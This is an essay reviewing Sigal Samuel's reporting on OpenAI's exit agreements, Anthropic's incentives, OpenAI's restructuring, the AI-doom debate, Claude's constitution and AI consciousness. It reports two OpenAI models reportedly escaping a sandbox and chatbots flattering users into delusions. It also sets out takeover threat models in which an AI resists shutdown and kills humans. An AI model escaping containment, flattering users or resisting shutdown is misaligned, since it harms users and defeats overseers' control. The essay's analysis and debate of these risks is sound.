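OpenAI gave new employees much of their pay in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. Their hiring paperwork required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within sixty days or lose those units, including units already earned. Lawyers normally use the term for a waiver of legal claims, and nobody Piper spoke to had given the line much thought. When employees left, they found that the release also barred them for life from criticising the company, even using public information, and from revealing that the agreement existed. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the sales where they might exchange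 their units for cash.

Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put at risk units worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, collects press estimates that value the units at roughly $1.7 million to $2 million. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when hired.

Altman apologised on 18 May. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Four days later Piper published leaked documents that made his claim not to have known hard to believe. According to Gizmodo's summary, Altman and other executives had signed papers that gave the company the power to take back former employees' equity. Some departing employees had only seven days to decide whether to sign their agreements, according to Vox. More than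 500 people may have signed. OpenAI then promised to remove the non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements and to release former staff from them, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual.

OpenAI's threat to cancel units worked without being carried out, so the fact that it never cancelled any is a poor defence. A person close to the company told Piper that they knew of nobody before Kokotajlo who had refused to sign. The agreements also mean that readers of Samuel's article can no longer take former employees' silence as a sign that they were content, and that her sources had a good reason to remain anonymous.

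On 4 June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter endorsed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism about risks, to set up anonymous channels to directors and regulators, to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish anyone who went public after those channels failed.

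The letter described no particular dangerous system or decision, a real weakness that Platformer pointed to in the title of a sceptical column, *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* But its signatories were asking for the freedom to give specifics without ruining themselves. Saunders (2024) included the letter in his testimony to a US Senate committee that September. AIWI credits the affair with influencing several bills, including a 2025 California law that protects whistleblowers at AI companies. OpenAI pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened in April 2024.

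### Anthropic and the incentives

Some of the people who left OpenAI joined Anthropic, including Leike in late May 2024. Anthropic's founders were former OpenAI employees who had left partly over safety. They had argued that research on the most dangerous systems requires an institution that builds large models and puts safety first. Samuel examined that idea in *It's Practically Impossible to Run a Big AI Company Ethically*, which Vox published on 5 August 2024. She found that Anthropic, despite its better reputation, was yielding to pressures similar to those on OpenAI. She blamed the incentives, whereas in May she had attributed OpenAI's troubles mostly to Sam Altman.

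The first was the incentive to keep building and releasing models. Anthropic staff had warned in a 2022 paper that the pursuit of profit and prestige would lead companies to deploy systems whose abilities they did not fully understand. A company that wants to influence the field must still stay near the front of it, and each release that keeps it there gives rivals a reason to hurry.

Website owners also complained that Anthropic's crawler, the program that collects the enormous amounts of text its models need, was overloading their servers. The head of iFixit, a site of repair guides, said the crawler had hit the site about a million times in a day. Anthropic answered that its crawler obeyed the standard file that websites use to refuse such visits. That leaves website owners responsible for knowing about the crawler and opting out.

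The third incentive was to raise money. Amazon had committed $4 billion to Anthropic and Google about $2 billion, and competition regulators were looking at both relationships. Anthropic said it remained independent and neither investor had a seat on its board. British regulators decided later that year not to open full investigations. Samuel's worry applied even without a formal takeover, because a company that needs billions more every year has to please the people who can supply them.

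Anthropic had two legal defences against this pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to balance profit against a stated public mission. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and were to gain the power to choose a majority of its directors. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a safety valve for an untested design, but it also allows investors to remove the restraint the trust is meant to place on them.

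Samuel's most damaging example was Anthropic's lobbying over SB 1047, a California bill to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The version before the legislature in July 2024 would have required developers to adopt safety plans against catastrophic harms, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue a company for breaking the rules before any disaster occurred. Anthropic offered its support that month only if lawmakers removed much of that power. It wanted companies to choose their own precautions and to be liable if a catastrophe followed, with the quality of their safety plans counting for or against them. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so the law might require the wrong ones.

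Samuel objected that this meant waiting until something had gone badly wrong. Liability can deter a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes, but no company can pay for a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it, let alone for extinction. Her objection is therefore strongest for the largest risks, which Anthropic itself warned about. She concluded that the public could not rely on well-meaning companies and that government had to change the incentives all AI companies face.

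Lawmakers amended the bill in mid-August, meeting several of Anthropic's requests. On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. One could say that Anthropic weakened a good bill or that it helped produce one it could defend in public. Either way, two companies with similar incentives took different positions, so a company's character still makes some difference. The veto also showed a problem with Samuel's remedy, since the industry can lobby politicians too.

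More recent evidence from inside Anthropic mostly supports her. In September 2026 a researcher there, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly agreed with some of this. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The company deserves credit for letting him say so in public and keep his job, and its training delay that November showed it could sometimes make a sacrifice. But it has kept building systems that its own staff think might kill everyone, for much the same reason it gave at the start, that others would build them anyway and with less care.

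Samuel discloses financial ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic in her articles. Vox's owner, Vox Media, signed a partnership with OpenAI on 29 May 2024, twelve days after "I lost trust" appeared. In later pieces, she mentions the deal and says Vox's reporting remains editorially independent. The foundation of James McClave, an early Anthropic investor, helps fund Future Perfect. Readers should know about both ties, but she criticised each company after the tie to it was in place.

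### The end of the profit cap

On 25 September 2024 OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, resigned, and reports emerged that the company planned to end the nonprofit's control of its for-profit arm. Within days, Samuel argued in *OpenAI as we knew it is dead* that Altman had sold out the public, because OpenAI had promised to share its profits with humanity and was now preparing to break that promise.

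OpenAI had promised to cap investors' returns. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. If it earned $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI set lower multiples for later investors. A cap of 100 times matters only if a company succeeds on an almost unprecedented scale, but OpenAI's founders thought AGI might bring that kind of wealth. Samuel had already argued that executives were remaking the world without the public's consent, and she saw the cap as at least a form of compensation.

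She expected the nonprofit to lose control, which was OpenAI's plan at the time. OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, and after what Built In's *OpenAI's For-Profit Era Begins. Can It Stay True to Its Mission?* called a "fierce backlash". Under the settlement of 28 October 2025, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and replace the company's directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the foundation's stake at 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion, with roughly 27 per cent held by Microsoft and 47 per cent by employees and other investors. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured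 concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets.

Her prediction about control was therefore wrong as a matter of law. It failed because public officials stepped in, as she had said in August they would need to. Her complaint about the money held up better, since the cap is gone and all shareholders now gain in proportion to their holdings.

Whether the public lost from the restructuring depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Using a simplified company with one investor, who put in $10 million, we can compare what the nonprofit would receive under the old cap with what it would receive from a 26 per cent share.

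| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share at 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | nothing | $260 million |
| $1.5 billion | $500 million | $390 million |
| $10 billion | $9 billion | $2.6 billion |

The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit below about $1.35 billion, but above that the old one soon becomes far better. The foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years, which would recover some of the difference. It has the advantage of owning something valuable now, and *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and to protecting society against AI's risks. But the public gave up most of its claim on the extreme outcome for which OpenAI's founders had designed the cap.

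### Control on paper

Critics doubt that the foundation has meaningful control over the company, because almost the same people sit on both boards. The foundation can replace the company's directors at any time, but most of the foundation's directors would have to remove themselves. The settlement gave the foundation a year to have a second director with no vote on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who had once worked at OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment one year after the settlement, counted only two such directors out of eleven and judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent.

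The other, Zico Kolter, chairs the committee that oversees safety across both organisations, so the two have more influence than their number suggests. They could still lose any vote of the full foundation board.

Selling shares to the public would test the arrangement further. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, and within days 42 state attorneys general were investigating it over user safety, data practices and child protection, according to Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. Catherine Bracy, one of the campaigners who pressed California to intervene, wants the federal securities regulator to examine the structure too. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points to a special "Class N" share that lets the foundation control the company's board even if it sells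 its entire 26 per cent stake. This protects the mission if the foundation's directors put it first, but if they don't, outside shareholders will have little power to replace them.

OpenAI's teams devoted to its mission have not lasted. In September 2024 Altman announced a mission alignment team to promote the company's stated purpose. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that by February 2026 the company had disbanded the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere. The column's author disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". The team was too small to steer a company of that size, and OpenAI still employs safety researchers in other groups. But this was the second time in two years that OpenAI had closed a team named for its commitment to the long-term mission.

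## Doom as a worldview, whose values AI should follow, and whether AI could be conscious

How much OpenAI's weak controls matter depends on how dangerous its technology could become. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley argued that a superintelligence would kill every human being. Samuel examined their case that month in a Vox essay, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*. She found many of their arguments "alarmingly compelling", but also found the opposing arguments compelling.

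### The case for doom

Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. He turned against building it after concluding that researchers were nowhere near knowing how to align it, though he thinks people could do so in principle. He told Samuel he still saw superintelligence as the only thing humanity could bet on to colonise the galaxies.

He and Soares blame the way companies make AI, which they describe as growing it rather than building it. Engineers who design a television understand how its parts work together. By contrast, a company makes a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, by feeding it huge amounts of text, from which it learns to predict which word is likely to come next. The result is a mass of numbers that can solve difficult problems, but nobody understands exactly how, so its makers have no reliable way to check what goals it has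 acquired.

Samuel gave flattery as an example of the problem. Some chatbots agreed so readily with their users that they led people into delusions, such as believing they were a messiah or had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Nobody trained the chatbots to do that, and ChatGPT, if asked, will say it shouldn't. Companies tried to remove the flattery but did not fully succeed. This is good evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody intended, and that a model can describe the right conduct without following it. It is much weaker evidence that an AI would kill everyone.

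The doomers' argument that AI could kill everyone usually relies on two ideas associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains both. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system at any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any final goal gives a system reason to gather resources and keep itself running. The atom-counting AI in Samuel's 2023 essay kills everyone to get more computers, and another system might kill everyone to avoid being switched off.

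The AI critic Gary Marcus objected in his review of the book that existing systems have shown no malice. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Mowshowitz replied that the authors expect indifference, not malice, since humans also destroy many things they don't hate that are in their way. A reader of his post had a better objection. A superintelligence would run on chips that wear out, and replacing them takes a global supply chain and the knowledge of millions of people, so killing those people would be insane. That is a reason to expect it to keep humans alive for as long as it needs them, though the reader acknowledged that humans could still lose control of their future.

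Yudkowsky has put the odds of doom at 99.5 per cent, and Soares told Samuel that his were "above 95 percent". Soares objected to the word "risk", comparing it to talking about "gravity risk" in a car speeding towards a cliff. Both want everyone to stop trying to build superintelligence, and would support bombing data centres if necessary.

Odds that high require near certainty at every step. Suppose someone has built a superintelligence, and extinction depends on four things: its goals differ from the ones its makers intended, those goals are incompatible with human survival, nobody corrects it in time, and it wins the resulting conflict. A person who is 95 per cent sure of each step, given the steps before it, should be only about 81 per cent sure of extinction. To reach 95 per cent overall, that person would have to be almost 99 per cent sure of each step.

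Marcus made a related complaint about the book's story of an AI takeover, which he thought relied on too many improbable events. Mowshowitz answered that a superintelligence would have backup plans. A plan that needs five separate events to go its way, each with even odds, works about 3 per cent of the time, but with ten such plans, all independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27 per cent. In practice the plans would not be independent, since an early failure could alert people. Backup plans also matter only if the system already has goals that conflict with human survival.

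### The normalist view

Samuel calls people who think AI is a normal technology "normalists." The view's best-known defenders are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, and they think society will adapt to it as it did to those technologies. In Samuel's summary, normalists think safety research and the right regulation can prevent anything truly catastrophic, including extinction.

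The blogger oliviahelens, who criticises Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, credits them with several good points. High test scores do not always mean that a system is useful, a capable system may still be unreliable, and institutions adopt new tools slowly, especially where safety is at stake. According to the post, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. They warn that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

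Slow adoption protects the public from bad products, but it offers less protection from a system that is still in the laboratory. Fortune reported that the employees' letter of July 2026 on pacing AI followed an incident in which two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a sandbox, a closed-off testing environment. Taking ten years to buy new software would not protect a hospital from such an escape. A normalist could still treat the incident as a familiar kind of security failure that engineers can fix, while Yudkowsky would see it as an early sign of what a more capable system will do.

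### What a worldview is

Samuel had this kind of disagreement in mind when she called the two positions worldviews. In her account, a worldview consists of foundational assumptions, evidence and methods for interpreting it, ways of making predictions, and values. These parts support one another, so a faulty one is hard to spot from outside. She compared the debate to the drawing that looks like a rabbit one moment and a duck the next. Samuel, who has training in philosophy, usually finds it easy to weigh competing arguments, but here she struggled to keep both in mind at once.

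Readers may not share Yudkowsky's hope of colonising the galaxies, and Samuel had criticised a similar hope in longtermism. But this hope is a reason to build superintelligence. The case for stopping is therefore stronger for readers who reject it, because they have even less to gain from taking the risk.

The essay's headline claims too much. Samuel wrote that anyone who wants to know whether to believe a worldview has to pick it apart, which means dealing with its arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe their own essay's goal as "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition". Since both sides hold worldviews, calling doom a worldview doesn't show which side is right.

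Kelsey Piper, the reporter who exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, wrote what amounts to a defender's reply in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* She wrote that when a book's central claim is that everyone will die, the only question that matters is whether the claim is correct. Raymond Arnold, who is less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares, argued in *The title is reasonable* that many people who complain about the title do not really disagree with the book's core thesis.

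Mowshowitz thinks the two authors are overconfident but that their argument does not depend on that confidence. Marcus's review supports him, because Marcus rejects certain doom yet agrees that nobody has solved alignment, that superintelligence might come relatively soon, and that AI's short-term benefits may not be worth its long-term risks. Someone who believes all that has good reason not to build superintelligence yet, even if the chance of extinction is only 10 per cent, though bombing data centres is much harder to justify at those odds than if extinction were certain.

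Samuel's method is more useful than her label. Clara Collier used much the same method in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, tracing the book's proposals for strict monitoring of chips to unstated beliefs. One is that the danger will come from a single superintelligence that no other system can monitor or counter. Another is that it will improve its own code so effectively that its supply of computing power will hardly matter. Collier also argued that gradual progress would give researchers several chances to get alignment right.

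Mowshowitz replied that the book does not depend on a sudden leap, and that several powerful AIs would leave even less room for error. He conceded that there is hope in the period when AI is between an ordinary person and Einstein, because researchers might use such systems to help with alignment. Evidence can help to answer how long that period lasts and how much researchers can learn in it.

Others doubt that any evidence could count against the doomers' claims. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the book offers parables where readers would expect proof. They have an interest in the answer because they work at Mechanize, an AI company whose work, critics say, will destroy the world. Nobody can test a prediction of extinction in advance, but the same is true of the prediction that society will adapt to superintelligence. Researchers can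 already test parts of the argument, such as whether training leaves models with unintended goals.

The picture of the rabbit and the duck is also misleading because it allows only two readings, and many people who study the question, including Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, are somewhere in between. In a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a commenter who appears to be MacAskill puts existential risk from AI at 1 to 10 per cent and sees no "deep worldview disagreement" with safety researchers who are more worried. They can discuss their different estimates without having to change each other's worldview.

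### Catastrophe by accumulation

Samuel asked in her essay whether the debate needed a different narrative, and Vox told newsletter subscribers that she thought the best view might be "something else entirely". Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, had already proposed an account that fits neither camp. She uses the term "decisive" for the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which one abrupt event ends humanity or ruins its prospects. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms build up and weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

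Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040 that involves no superintelligence. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch nearly everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The harms reinforce one another. For example, when people resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents, markets crash, and riots spread among people who no longer trust any source of information. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

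To the objection that humanity has survived the collapse of civilisations before, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and she points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show how fast trouble spreads, but those economies recovered, so it is a poor example of permanent collapse. She also allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which the accumulated harm is catastrophic but not existential. That version is easier to believe, and it would still justify much of what she proposes. She wants central control over the most advanced AI development, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and many separate bodies that monitor different sectors and share data, as financial regulators do.

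Kasirzadeh hopes her account can reconcile the AI ethics and AI safety camps, which have often dismissed each other's concerns. She cites Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that his worries differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not regard as "existentially serious". According to Religion News Service, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who are on the ethics side, wrote in *The AI Con* that many doomers have built careers on developing the technology they fear. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* made the same charge against Sam Altman. The charge fits Altman much better than it fits Yudkowsky, who wants the whole industry to stop.

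The quarrel continued in May 2026, when a speaker on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 complained that the main speaker at an event had mentioned data centres and labour only in passing and then concentrated on doom. The sceptic Cal Newport takes a position closer to Kasirzadeh's. After the warnings from Anthropic's staff that September, he argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create superintelligence. Relying on that would be risky, because the companies' own employees think they may be close to automating AI research. But his other claim, that the pursuit itself can do harm, holds whether or not the companies succeed.

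If harms accumulate, both camps have reason to support protection against deepfakes, limits on surveillance and better security for power grids. They would still disagree about priorities. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that a superintelligence will kill everyone will see such measures as nearly irrelevant. Many people in the ethics camp will not want to justify their work as a way to prevent extinction, because an algorithm that rejects women for jobs wrongs them even if civilisation never collapses.

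### Who writes Claude's values

Even if researchers learned to align AI, someone would have to choose its values. At Anthropic, much of that job falls to Amanda Askell, a philosopher who wrote most of the document describing the character the company wants its chatbot, Claude, to have. Samuel interviewed her for *Claude has an 80-page "soul document"* (2026). Anthropic calls the document a constitution. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that it directly shapes Claude's behaviour, and they list several Claude models among the contributors.

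Askell first gave Claude specific rules, but came to think it needed a broader understanding of how to be a good person. Samuel identified this as virtue ethics, the tradition that puts good character before rules. Its central virtue is *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for the judgment to see what a particular situation requires. A person with good judgment usually obeys the law but, like Rosa Parks, may sometimes be right to break it. The approach suits a chatbot that has to answer millions of people in situations no rule-writer foresaw, but it makes the company harder to hold to account, because outsiders can test whether a model follows a rule more easily than whether it has good judgment.

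Samuel first asked Askell how she could know that she was shaping Claude's soul and not "just shaping the type of soul Claude pretends to have". Askell said that she wanted more and better science on this, and that for now she often judged models as a whole, looking for more nuance and understanding in their answers. Her reply is candid, but it doesn't solve the problem Yudkowsky and Soares raise, because even the person who wrote most of Claude's values has to infer from its behaviour whether it has acquired them.

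Samuel also asked whether Askell should have the right to write Claude's values. *Open problems with Claude's constitution* proposes that Anthropic always consult Askell and the latest Claude model before changing the document, and announce publicly if it overrides either of them. This would make changes more visible, but people outside the company would have no say in them. Samuel argued in 2023 that AI companies need the public's consent, and the proposal falls well short of that standard.

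### Whether AI could suffer

Claude's constitution leaves open whether Claude can suffer, and in it Anthropic apologises in case the company is contributing to something like suffering. Samuel wrote about that possibility in 2025 in *AI systems could become conscious. What if they hate their lives?* A reader who believed there were souls inside ChatGPT, one of them named Kai, had sent Samuel her evidence. Samuel did not think that current language models were conscious, meaning that they had a point of view and that it felt like something to be them. But she thought Kai had raised a good question about future systems. She later wrote a guide for people who believe that their chatbot has become conscious.

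In a survey of 166 consciousness researchers, more than two-thirds answered "yes" or "probably yes" when asked if machines could be conscious, now or in the future, and 3 per cent said no. Many who think it possible accept computational functionalism, the view that any hardware can support consciousness if it performs the right computations. On this view, pain might be a signal that things are going much worse than expected. Opponents hold that consciousness needs a living body, perhaps because it evolved to help animals survive danger. Kyle Fish, who studies AI welfare at Anthropic, has estimated a 15 per cent chance that current systems are conscious.

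Testing AI for consciousness is difficult because language models learn from human writing and will talk about feelings whether or not they have any. The philosopher Jonathan Birch compared them to actors: a viewer of *The Lord of the Rings* learns about Frodo's needs but very little about those of Elijah Wood, who plays him. When two copies of Claude talked to each other, they tended to drift into discussing cosmic unity. Robert Long, who directs the AI welfare group Eleos AI, suspected that each copy was affirming and amplifying what the other had written.

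The philosopher Susan Schneider and her colleague Edwin Turner proposed asking an AI questions that should be easy only for a conscious being. The AI must not yet have read about consciousness on the internet, so the test can't be used on the models people use now. Birch, Long and other researchers instead checked AI designs against the leading theories of consciousness. They concluded in 2023 that no current system was conscious, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one that met the theories' criteria. Their method depends on at least one of those theories being right.

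Samuel suggested that consciousness may have no single defining feature, and that the concept might be best understood as a practical tool for deciding who deserves moral concern. But if people call something conscious because they have decided to care about it, its consciousness cannot be their reason for caring. Schneider and Long avoid this circular reasoning by requiring one feature, a point of view on the world. Samuel found this requirement reasonable.

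Birch and Long told Samuel that companies should avoid creating conscious AI. But Birch thought a moratorium unlikely, because companies might create conscious AI by accident as they enlarge their models, and he proposed licences for any work that carries even a small risk of doing so. Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status?* (2025) objected that it was too early to spend significant resources on the subject while AI was already causing harm through bias and disinformation. Samuel answered this kind of worry by citing a 2019 study, which found that supporters of animal rights were more likely to support help for the sick, immigrants and minorities. She acknowledged that the pattern might not extend to AI.

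Samuel expects the interests of AIs and humans to conflict sooner or later. Fish told her this was not yet the right question to ask, but that is hard to reconcile with his own estimate of 15 per cent. Schneider called Anthropic's welfare research "ethics-washing". She feared that a company whose chatbot had urged someone to harm themselves could say the AI had become conscious and acted on its own. Legislators could address that danger now by making companies liable for what their systems do, whether or not those systems are conscious.
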